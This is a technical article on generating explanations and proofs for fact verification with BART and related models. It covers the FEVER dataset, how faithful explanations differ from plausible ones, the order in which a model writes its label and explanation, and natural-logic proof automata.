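# Generating proofs with BART for explainable fact verification, and testing whether explanations are faithful

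## Claims, verdicts and what makes an explanation faithful

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a body of text supports a claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to do either. Given access to Wikipedia and the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the USA's most populous county, a system should find the relevant sentences and give the verdict "supported". Many systems also write an explanation, either in ordinary sentences or as a formal proof. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the system arrived at its verdict. Readers will naturally assume that it does, though an unfaithful explanation can read just as well as a faithful one.

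### The task and the FEVER dataset

The Rodney King claim comes from the FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset and a simple three-step system, and most later work kept those steps, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020). Document retrieval searches Wikipedia for pages relevant to the claim, here the pages on the 1992 Los Angeles riots and Los Angeles County. Sentence selection then picks evidence from those pages, here one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that describes the county as the most populous in the USA. A classifier compares the claim with the selected sentences and outputs one of the three verdicts. This claim needs both sentences, and about 17% of FEVER's claims likewise need evidence from more than one sentence.

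The 2018 system got the verdict right for 50.91% of test claims. When Thorne and colleagues also required correct evidence for supported and refuted claims, the figure fell to 31.87%. Later classifiers do much better, but the gap still matters because it means a system can give the right verdict without having found the right evidence.

A verdict is always relative to the source text. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. They also told annotators to be cautious. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", since people can hold two citizenships, so the correct verdict is "not enough information".

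FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators started from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short claims, each stating a single fact. They then altered those claims in six ways. The annotation guidelines illustrate the alterations with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
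| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

Natural logic, a method of reasoning directly over ordinary sentences, inspired this list. In a separate stage, annotators chose each claim's verdict without knowing which sentence the claim came from. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the evidence sentences. Five people independently labelled a sample of claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

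### Encoder-decoder models and BART

The last step of the pipeline can be an encoder-decoder model instead of a classifier. This kind of model takes in a whole text and then generates another, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The encoder turns the input into a sequence of vectors using self-attention, which lets each position use information from every other. The decoder generates the output from left to right, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already generated.

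In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) presented T5, a model that treats translation, summarisation and classification as tasks with text input and text output. For one classification task, the input contains the premise "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", and the target output is the word "entailment". Fact verification can use the same format, with the claim and evidence as input and a verdict such as "refuted" as output.

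Training uses pairs of an input text $x$ and a target text $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

In words, the model should give high probability to each correct token, given the input and the correct tokens before it. Supplying the correct earlier tokens instead of the model's own is called teacher forcing. Since the target is text, it can include an explanation as well as a verdict without changing the formula. But the formula measures only how well the model predicts the target text, and no term in it measures how the model reached the verdict.

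BART is an encoder-decoder model that Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, pretrained by damaging text and having the model restore it. Pretraining is training on unlabelled text before fine-tuning on a particular task. The researchers compared several kinds of damage and chose two for the large model. Text infilling replaces spans of varying length, three tokens on average, with a single mask symbol each, so the model must predict how many tokens are missing as well as which ones. Sentence permutation shuffles the sentences. They trained the large model on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text, masking 30% of the tokens in each document.

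Learning to repair damaged documents gives BART practice at both reading and writing. BERT, an earlier model that also learned by filling in masked words, uses context on both sides of a gap but predicts the missing tokens independently, which makes it awkward for generating text. GPT writes fluently from left to right but cannot use what comes later in the text. BART's encoder reads the whole damaged document, and its decoder writes the whole repaired one. Lewis and colleagues point out that this closely resembles tasks such as summarisation, where the output copies and rearranges material from the input. A plain left-to-right language model did better than BART on the one generation task where the input only loosely constrained the output. In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) later trained an encoder-decoder model to write proofs out of spans copied from the claim and the evidence,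 so its output is very tightly constrained.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

FEVER is a good case for telling them apart. In trials, most of its annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this, but the pattern remains in the data. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier on the claims alone, without evidence, and it got 61.7% of verdicts right, where guessing would get 33.3%. In the training set, 83% of claims containing "did not" have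 the verdict refuted.

Suppose a model is given the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" and evidence that he played point guard for them for 13 seasons. It returns "refuted" only because the claim contains "did not", and a text generator then adds, "Johnson spent 13 seasons with the Lakers, so the claim is false." This explanation is correct, follows from the evidence and would satisfy most readers, but it is unfaithful because the evidence had no influence on the verdict. If the model were given the alternative evidence that Schuster and colleagues wrote for this claim, "He played for the Giants and no other team", it would still return "refuted", although the right answer would then be "supported".

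A faithful explanation of the same verdict would be "refuted, because the claim contains the words *did not*". This explanation is implausible because those words are no reason to believe anything about Magic Johnson, but it better predicts how the model will treat the next claim.

Models that do receive the evidence rely on the same shortcut. Schuster and colleagues tested three classifiers that take both claim and evidence, and these scored between 80.8% and 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims. On newly written pairs, from a test set designed so that the claim alone doesn't reveal the verdict, they scored between 55.9% and 58.7%, not far above chance. Such models can still use evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached 61.50% accuracy with the claim alone and 88.93% with the evidence added.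 So for any single verdict, either the evidence or the wording of the claim may have been decisive.

The explanation's text does not show how the model reached its verdict. The sentence about 13 seasons would be faithful if it came from a model that had compared the claim with the evidence, but the same sentence would be unfaithful if the model had matched on "did not". Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

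Training on good explanations does not guarantee faithfulness either. A common design adds a separate generator, trained on human-written explanations, to justify a verdict the model has already reached. Jacovi and Goldberg use this post-hoc design as their example of plausibility without any assurance of faithfulness. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that even when one large network writes both the label and the explanation, it could learn to predict labels and imitate human explanations equally well without relying on shared information for the two. They cite the developers of one such model, who warn that it might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

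Similarity to a human-written explanation is a poor measure of faithfulness, because the human explanation records why a person would choose the verdict rather than why the model did. In the Magic Johnson case, the unfaithful sentence would score well on this measure and the faithful one would score terribly. The problem is worse when the model's verdict is wrong, because a faithful explanation must then reflect the mistake, which a correct human explanation will not contain. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that word-overlap scores such as BLEU are poor measures even of plausibility, because one verdict can have many valid explanations and the scores correlate weakly with human ratings.

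Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights would still misrepresent which words mattered to the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third quality beside the other two.

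Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation usually simplifies what the model computed, so it loses information and will diverge from the computation for some inputs. Counterexamples therefore nearly always exist, and a strict test will reject every method without showing which ones are good enough to use. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be reliable for film reviews but not for question answering, or for short claims but not for long ones.

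This argument applies less to a system that computes its verdict from the explanation alone. Researchers call such explanations faithful by construction, and Krishna and colleagues claim this property for their proofs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such claims should still be tested like any others. They cite attention weights, which some researchers took to be a built-in explanation of a model's output until later work cast doubt on that view.

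### Who needs a faithful explanation

A fact-check published by a human shows which source settled the matter and how the checker understood the claim, so a reader can disagree with it. Automated systems generally leave this out, according to *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026). A verdict alone does not show which document was decisive, what would have to change for the verdict to flip, or whether the same claim in other words would have received the same verdict. Readers therefore can't tell confident mistakes from correct answers. Kekatos and colleagues call the missing piece a warrant, meaning a record, separate from the verdict, that someone else can check.

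A reader who disputes a verdict needs to know which evidence it rests on. If the explanation cites a sentence that had no influence on the verdict, showing that the sentence is wrong or irrelevant does not challenge the verdict. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers, who also wanted their tools to give explanations that point to specific pieces of evidence and trace the path to the verdict. One, a director at a Polish organisation, said that labelling claims true or false without any explanation would amount to censorship.

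Explanations also change how people check verdicts. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers judged whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts and could open the underlying documents with a click. They rated this evidence as the most useful source of information, but used it less often when the system also supplied a written explanation. They did go back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This would do little to protect them from a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which gives the reader no cue to look further.

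An implausible explanation is often more useful to a developer than a plausible one. "Refuted, because the claim contains *did not*" points to a defect in the training data. Schuster and colleagues partly remedied this defect by giving more weight in training to claims whose verdicts went against the usual pattern for such phrases, which raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs from 58.3% to 61.6%. A developer who saw only fluent sentences about Johnson's 13 seasons would have no reason to look for the defect.

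Auditors have to convince others that a system works as its operator says. Kekatos and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have independent yearly audits of how they reduce risks, and that its AI Act requires assessments of high-risk AI systems. Neither law names fact-checking systems, and Kekatos and colleagues say only that both create demand for evidence an auditor can examine. Accuracy figures are weak evidence for an auditor, because the standard benchmarks give the same score to a system that derives its verdict from a proof and to one that outputs the same label without a proof.

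Kekatos and colleagues propose checking whether the evidence a system consulted logically entails the justification it published. This would catch invented facts. But the Magic Johnson explanation would pass if "consulted" only means that the system retrieved the sentence, because the evidence does entail it. To catch that case, an auditor has to establish which parts of the input the verdict depended on.

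## Choosing whether the model writes the label or the explanation first

An encoder-decoder model that produces both a label and an explanation has to write one of them first. Its decoder works from left to right, so the explanation can influence the label only if it comes first. In some designs that put the explanation first, the label depends on the explanation alone.

### Two datasets of human-written explanations

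Most experiments on this choice use datasets from tasks close to fact verification, such as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The premise corresponds to the evidence and the hypothesis to the claim. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, asked crowdworkers to explain the correct labels in an existing dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. For the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", the label is entailment and the explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." The instructions asked for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women", rather than just a remark that the people might not be women.

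*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann et al., 2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset of explanations collected for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." CoS-E is far smaller than e-SNLI. Version 1.0 has 7,610 training questions with three choices each, and version 1.11 has 9,741 with five choices each. Many of its explanations also make no sense, according to *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts et al., 2020). For example, the explanation for a question whose answer is "cooties" is "american horror comedy film directed".

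### Three factorisations

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the label and $e$ the explanation. A label-first model computes

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y).$$

An explanation-first model computes

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e).$$

In a pipeline, one model writes the explanation and a separate model predicts the label from the explanation alone:

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid e).$$

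By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution over labels and explanations can be factored with either the label or the explanation first. Neither order rules out any combination of label and explanation, and the orders differ only in which one the model computes first. The pipeline adds a restriction because its last term does not include $x$, so any information in the input that matters for the label has to pass through the explanation.

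Rajani and colleagues call it "reasoning" when the model explains before it predicts, and "rationalization" when it explains a label it already has. Whether one network or two do the work is a separate choice. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, built all four combinations with T5:

| | Reasoning: the explanation depends on the input only | Rationalising: the explanation depends on the input and a label |
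|---|---|---|
| One network learns both tasks | It predicts the label from the input, and separately writes an explanation from the input | It predicts the label, then explains it |
| One network's explanations feed another | One network writes an explanation, and the other predicts the label from the input and the explanation | One network writes an explanation for every possible label, and the other scores each label together with its explanation |

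In the top left cell, the two outputs share parameters but neither depends on the other, so the factorisation is $p(y \mid x)\,p(e \mid x)$. The design at the bottom right shows that a rationalising model need not be post-hoc. For fact verification, this model would write one case each for "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", then compare them before choosing a verdict.

### The training strings

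Narang and colleagues trained T5 to generate explanations for its predictions without changing its architecture or loss, and named the result WT5, short for "Why, T5?". They put the word "explain" at the start of the input and added the explanation after the label in the target. Examples without "explain" have only the label as their target. Both kinds of example can be mixed in one training set, so only some of the data needs explanations.

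Wiegreffe and colleagues used this format for a label-first model and wrote matching strings for a pipeline. For the truck example they look like this:

| Model | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Label-first | explain nli hypothesis: A man is touching a truck. premise: A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck. | entailment explanation: Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it. |
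| Pipeline, explanation writer | the same as above | Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it. |
| Pipeline, label predictor | nli explanation: Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it. | entailment |

Moving the label to the end of the label-first target would turn it into an explanation-first target.

The format also works for BART. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) applied it to BART in *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media* and called the result WBART. The input is "explain symptom post:" followed by a social media post. A typical target is "positive explanation: I absolutely hate myself", where the explanation is a span copied from the post. Across five combinations of training and test data, WT5 and WBART both averaged an F1 score of 0.91 for classification. They also did about equally well at copying the spans annotators marked.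 For fact verification, the input would contain the claim and evidence, and the target would start with the verdict.

### What each order allows

A label-first decoder finishes the label before it starts the explanation, so the explanation it generates for an example cannot affect that example's label. Training on explanations can still affect labels, because it changes the model's parameters.

A model that writes the label first can still give a faithful explanation, because it may use the same parts of the input for both outputs. Wiegreffe and colleagues found signs of such an association in T5. But writing the label first does not guarantee it, and a label-first model could easily produce the unfaithful Magic Johnson explanation.

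Learning to explain can also lower a model's accuracy. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, T5 trained on labels alone got 90.95% of e-SNLI labels right, and the label-first model got 90.81%. On CoS-E the drop was larger, from 69.16% to 64.84% on version 1.0 and from 61.75% to 55.61% on version 1.11.

An explanation-first model also conditions on the explanation when it predicts the label, so the explanation can affect the label. Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT to continue each question with an explanation, using the prompt "commonsense says", and gave a BERT classifier both the question and the explanation. BERT's accuracy on the development questions was 63.8% without these explanations and 72.6% with them, so the explanations must have changed some of its answers. Stronger models may not get this benefit. Hase and colleagues, who rebuilt this design with T5, concluded that existing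 methods struggle to learn from human explanations.

Even when the model writes the explanation first, the explanation may not determine the label, which may already be implicit in the encoder's vectors before the decoder starts. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model can hardly write an explanation without implicitly predicting a label to explain. For example, the model could predict "refuted" from the words "did not" in its input, write an explanation to fit, and then output the same label it would have output without the explanation.

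The label may even disagree with the explanation before it. *E-BART* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) uses BART to build a fact verification model that writes the explanation first. The model takes in the claim and the evidence, with a separator symbol between them. The decoder writes the explanation and then processes the finished explanation again, and a small classifier turns the final vector into a verdict. Given the claim that CBS was the network that aired *The Millers*, the model wrote that the series aired on CBS but that the evidence "does not say whether it was the network that aired it". That explanation seems to fit "not enough information", yet the model returned "supported". The verdict was correct, but a reader could not have inferred it from the explanation.

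### The cost of predicting from the explanation alone

A pipeline closes this gap because its label predictor receives only the explanation. Camburu and colleagues tried one on e-SNLI with two LSTMs, an older kind of network. They had reason to expect it to work, since a classifier given only the human explanations predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. The pipeline got 81.71% of labels right, against 83.96% for a label-first model. They also checked explanations by hand in a sample of 100 test examples and judged 64.27% of the pipeline's explanations correct, against 34.68% for the label-first model, counting only the examples the label-first model had labelled correctly.

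They concluded that a correct label from the pipeline is more likely to rest on the right reasons than one from the label-first model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because they had picked the label-first model for its label accuracy and the pipeline for the quality of its text, and only the pipeline had an attention mechanism. Without attention, the pipeline's share of correct explanations was 49.8%.

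Another of their experiments offers some support for the conclusion. A network that received only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right, but a similar network wrote only about 7 correct explanations. This suggests that shortcuts that work for predicting labels are much less useful for writing explanations. The evidence is weaker for a model that receives the full input, because it can use a shortcut to predict the label and still use the premise to write its explanation.

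Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the comparison with T5. They trained a label predictor on human explanations, without the input, and then gave it explanations from different sources. For CoS-E, it also received the answer choices, but not the question. The last row of the table is for a predictor that received both the explanation and the full input. The figures are percentages of labels predicted correctly.

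| What the label predictor reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the pipeline's writer | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Explanation from the label-first model | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Human explanation | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Human explanation and the input | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |

The top row also gives the accuracy of the whole pipeline. On CoS-E v1.0, this is more than 11 points below the 64.84% that the label-first model achieved with its own labels, although the pipeline has twice as many parameters. The writer is not given the label it is supposed to explain, and the predictor has only the writer's output, so it cannot correct the writer's mistakes.

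The label-first model's explanations point to the correct label more often, which Wiegreffe and colleagues take as a sign of better quality. But some of that advantage may come from repeating the label. For the hamburger question, their label-first model answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". A predictor can recover the label from this explanation, even though it gives no reason for the answer.

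If the model wrote better explanations, accuracy in the top row could in principle rise, but the difference between the last two rows would remain because people wrote those explanations. Adding the input to a human explanation raised accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on CoS-E v1.11. A pipeline assumes that the explanation is sufficient, meaning that $p(y \mid e)$ is the same as $p(y \mid x, e)$, in which case adding the input would not have raised accuracy.

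The explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" answers a question about what people are trying to do. A predictor that isn't given the question has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without that context. People normally write explanations for readers who can see the question, so they leave out what those readers already know.

The same explanation can even support opposite labels. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". If the premise is that a woman is in the park, this sentence explains both why the premise entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". The same problem occurs in fact verification. For the claim that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, E-BART's explanation was that she wrote four books, including two novels. This refutes the claim, but it would support the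 claim that she was an author, and a predictor that reads only the explanation cannot identify which claim is being checked.

The gain on e-SNLI is much smaller, probably because annotators were told to write explanations that make sense on their own. Dataset designers could give that instruction more often, but Wiegreffe and colleagues object that predicting a label without the input would be no more natural as a result.

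The pipeline guarantees that the label depends only on the explanation, but the label may depend on the explanation's phrasing rather than its meaning. Crowdworkers for e-SNLI often used set phrases, such as "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." for neutral pairs. Camburu and colleagues filtered out the least informative of these, but a predictor could still learn to choose labels from the phrasing. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the explanation writer produces its explanations. If the writer argues against every claim containing "did not", the predictor will return "refuted" because of that argument, and readers of the argument won't learn about the shortcut.

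### Free-text explanations in fact-checking

The first fact-checking systems to write explanations did so by summarising the evidence. Brand and colleagues describe three from 2020. Atanasova and colleagues used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to encode the claim and evidence. One output network then classified the claim while another selected sentences for a summary. Kotonya and Toni checked public health claims with separate BERT models for the verdict and the summary, and their summaries used new wording instead of copied sentences. Stammbach and Ash used GPT-3 to summarise the evidence in relation to the claim and a different system to produce the verdict.

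Stammbach and Ash also published GPT-3's explanations as a dataset, e-FEVER, which covers 67,687 FEVER claims. Later models trained on it, including E-BART, therefore learn to produce explanations like GPT-3's rather than like those of human fact-checkers. In nearly a fifth of the training examples, GPT-3 classified the evidence as insufficient and returned only a default placeholder.

If the explanation generator in such a system does not receive the verdict, the two outputs can contradict each other. *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022) instead gives the generator the predicted verdict along with the claim and evidence. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward explanations from which a BERT classifier can recover the verdict. This makes the two outputs agree by fitting the explanation to the verdict, so the generator is trained to support the verdict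 it receives even when that verdict is wrong.

Brand and colleagues objected that a separate explanation model does not describe the verdict model's decisions, and offered E-BART as an alternative. They compared it with two separate BART models trained on the same data. Verdict accuracy was similar, at 78.2% for E-BART and 78.9% for the separate models. They then trained another BART model to predict verdicts from the claim and the explanation. Its predictions matched E-BART's verdicts 86.8% of the time and the separate models' verdicts 85.8%.

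Brand and colleagues say this is not conclusive proof, and a one-point difference is slight. The test also measures only whether the explanation and the verdict agree, which they can do even if the explanation had no influence on the verdict. In a follow-up, *A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements*, Roitero, Soprano and Demartini calibrated E-BART so that its output could be used to measure confidence in the verdict.

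E-BART's explanations affected readers' judgements. Brand and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge claims as true or false, with or without an explanation. Out of 260 judgements in each condition, workers accepted false claims 93 times with explanations and 122 times without. They also rejected true claims more often with explanations, 47 times instead of 34, so part of the effect was a general increase in scepticism.

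More recent systems build on large language models and often write a lot of text before the verdict. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to check claims against a document. The name refers to the claim's faithfulness to the document, not the explanation's faithfulness to the model. FaithLens writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning), then an explanation for the user, and then the label.

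A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, wrote the training examples for FaithLens. Si and colleagues discarded examples with a wrong label or an explanation that did not make the correct label more probable to the model they were training. They then used reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct label and another for an explanation that leads a weaker model to the correct label. FaithLens averaged 86.4 on 12 benchmarks, slightly above GPT-5.2 at 86.1. Neither reward depends on whether FaithLens used its explanation to reach the label, and an explanation that simply states the answer could receive the second reward.

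Si and colleagues also prompted general-purpose models to write their explanations before their labels, and report that this had little or no effect on accuracy. One possible reason is that these models would have reached the same labels without the explanations.

Models can now produce a verdict and a fluent explanation from a prompt, without any training on explanations. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, tested three models this way on 84 false claims that misrepresent a scientific study. With the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 called 74.60% of the claims incorrect, Qwen3-32B 73.41% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 44.58%. When the models reached the right verdict, Ghafoor and colleagues accepted more than 80% of each model's lines of reasoning as valid. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, 86.9%, so good explanations were a poor guide to accurate verdicts.

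All three models did better without the study, calling between 76.59% and 84.92% of the claims incorrect. They may have learned from public reviews of these claims. Since all the claims were false, a model that tends to answer "incorrect" would also score well. Either way, a model can reach the right verdict without the study, so an explanation that cites the study may not describe what determined the verdict.

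### Matching the order to the purpose

The label-first order suits a system that mainly produces verdicts, such as one that screens thousands of claims a day. The system can stop after the label and write an explanation only when someone asks for one. The reader should treat that explanation as a separate argument for the verdict and check it against the evidence. A developer should not rely on it to learn why the model made a mistake.

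Writing the explanation first is more useful when someone will edit it before accepting the verdict. A fact-checker can correct a mistaken sentence and have the model predict the verdict again. Researchers can replace the explanation with a different one and measure how often the verdict changes. If it rarely changes, the order has made little practical difference.

For a disputed verdict or an audit, an explanation is most useful when the verdict depends entirely on it, which is true only in the pipeline. Much of the pipeline's disadvantage comes from writing explanations in ordinary sentences, which leave out the question and can fit opposite labels. ProoFVer also bases the verdict on the explanation alone, but its explanation is a proof that includes the claim, with each piece set beside the evidence. A fixed set of rules, rather than a second network, then derives the verdict from the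 proof.

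## Natural-logic proofs and how they determine a verdict

ProoFVer turns a proof into a verdict using rules from natural logic, in which inferences are made by changing the words of a sentence instead of translating it into formulas. For example, "some parrots talk" entails "some birds talk", because every parrot is a bird. A proof pairs spans of the claim with spans of the evidence, and each pair has an operator for the relation between them. The verdict depends only on the sequence of operators.

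### From syllogisms to NatLog

*A Brief History of Natural Logic* (van Benthem, 2007) traces the idea back to Aristotle's syllogisms and to medieval logicians, who studied when a more general or more specific word can replace a word in a sentence. In "some parrots talk", a more general word such as "birds" can replace "parrots", so logicians call that position upward monotone. The position of "fish" in "no fish talk" is downward monotone, because the sentence entails "no carp talk" but not "no animals talk".

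In the 1980s, van Benthem proposed that much everyday reasoning consists of simple inferences like these, which operate directly on the surface form of sentences. He and Sánchez Valencia developed calculi that use a sentence's grammatical structure to mark its words as upward or downward. In "No mortal man can slay every dragon", "man" is downward, so it follows that no mortal Dutchman can slay every dragon. "Dragon" is inside the scope of both "every" and "no". Each reverses the direction, and the two reversals cancel, so it also follows that no mortal man can slay every animal.

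Natural logic is appealing in practice because it avoids translating ordinary sentences into formal logic, which is very hard. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, cite a system based on first-order logic that found a proof for less than 4% of the problems in a standard test of textual inference. They also point out that the monotonicity calculus handles containment, where one expression is more general than another, but not exclusion, where two expressions can't both apply. It therefore can't derive "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat". A fact verification system must handle exclusion, because refuting a claim means showing that the evidence rules it out.

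MacCartney and Manning added exclusion and implemented the result in a system called NatLog. They tested it on the single-premise problems in FraCaS, a collection of inference problems grouped by linguistic phenomenon. NatLog got 70% of them right, and 89% of the entailments it predicted were correct.

### Seven relations

MacCartney and Manning treat an expression as a set. The word "crow" stands for the set of all crows, and a whole sentence stands for the set of possible situations in which it is true. Take two sets $x$ and $y$ inside a universe $U$. There are four regions to check: things in both sets, things only in $x$, things only in $y$, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 16 combinations. Nine of these arise only when one of the sets is empty or contains everything, and few useful expressions are like that. The other seven are the relations of natural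 logic:

| Relation | Definition | Example ($x$, $y$) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | $x = y$ | couch, sofa |
| Forward entailment | $x \subset y$ | crow, bird |
| Reverse entailment | $x \supset y$ | European, French |
| Negation | $x \cap y = \emptyset$ and $x \cup y = U$ | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | $x \cap y = \emptyset$ and $x \cup y \neq U$ | cat, dog |
| Cover | $x \cap y \neq \emptyset$ and $x \cup y = U$ | animal, nonhuman |
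| Independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo |

Negation and alternation both mean that two expressions exclude each other. In negation the two expressions also cover everything, as "human" and "nonhuman" do, while in alternation some things fit neither, as with "cat" and "dog". Most antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", are alternations, and so are the names of two different people.

ProoFVer drops cover and uses the other six relations as its operators. Krishna and colleagues give "not a novel" and "fiction" as a rare pair to which cover would apply, and they assign it independence instead. ProoFVer still distinguishes negation from alternation. If the claim contains "is a short story", the evidence span "is not a short story" gets negation and "is a novel" gets alternation.

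### Combining the steps

A proof usually has several steps, so the relations have to be combined. MacCartney and Manning define the join of two relations $R$ and $S$ as

$$R \bowtie S = \{(x, z) : \text{there is a } y \text{ such that } (x, y) \in R \text{ and } (y, z) \in S\}.$$

For example, "fish" and "human" are in alternation, and "human" and "nonhuman" are in negation. Joining these two relations gives forward entailment from "fish" to "nonhuman", which is correct because every fish is nonhuman.

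Some joins, such as two alternations in a row, don't determine how the first expression relates to the last. "Cat" excludes "dog" and "dog" excludes "Siamese cat", but "cat" contains "Siamese cat". If the last term is "horse" instead, both exclusions still hold, but "cat" excludes "horse". Of the 49 possible joins, 17 are indeterminate like this, and NatLog treats them all as independence. Long chains therefore tend to lose information. When MacCartney and Manning joined random relations, they knew nothing about how the two ends were related after an average of five joins.

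The relation between two words may differ from the relation between the sentences that contain them. Kissing someone involves touching them, so "kiss" forward-entails "touch". But with negation, "didn't touch" entails "didn't kiss", not the other way around. NatLog handles this with projection, which adjusts each relation for its context. Under "not", forward and reverse entailment swap, as do alternation and cover.

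The Stimpy inference uses both operations:

| Sentence | Relation for this edit, after projection | Relation to "Stimpy is a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Stimpy is a dog | alternation | alternation |
| Stimpy is not a dog | negation | forward entailment |
| Stimpy is not a poodle | forward entailment | forward entailment |

In the last edit, "dog" reverse-entails "poodle", and the "not" turns this into forward entailment.

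ProoFVer has no separate projection step. The operators that BART writes go straight into the automaton, so each one must already account for the context. Suppose the claim is "Ann did not touch Bob" and the evidence is "Ann did not kiss Bob". If the proof pairs only "touch" with "kiss" and labels the pair forward entailment, the verdict will wrongly be "supported". A longer span that includes "did not" makes the right operator easier to find.

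### The automaton

Angeli and Manning (2014), in *NaturalLI*, used natural logic to search a database of 270 million entries for a sentence that proves or disproves a query. For instance, "The cat ate a mouse" disproves "no carnivores eat animals". They showed that a program doesn't need the full table of joins if it only has to determine whether an inference is valid, invalid or of unknown validity. Equivalence and forward entailment count as valid, negation and alternation as invalid, and the rest as unknown.

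This simplification loses nothing, because relations in the same group always lead to the same group at the next step. For example, adding a negation to a negation gives equivalence, and adding a negation to an alternation gives forward entailment, both of which are valid.

A finite-state automaton, which is a fixed table of states and transitions, determines the verdict from the proof's operators. Krishna and colleagues adopted an existing automaton and renamed its states after the three verdicts. A proof starts in the state "supported" because an unchanged sentence entails itself. Each operator then determines the next state, and the state after the last operator is the verdict.

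| Operator | From "supported" | From "refuted" | From "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | supported | refuted | not enough information |
| Forward entailment | supported | not enough information | not enough information |
| Reverse entailment | not enough information | refuted | not enough information |
| Negation | refuted | supported | not enough information |
| Alternation | refuted | not enough information | not enough information |
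| Cover (not in ProoFVer) | not enough information | supported | not enough information |
| Independence | not enough information | not enough information | not enough information |

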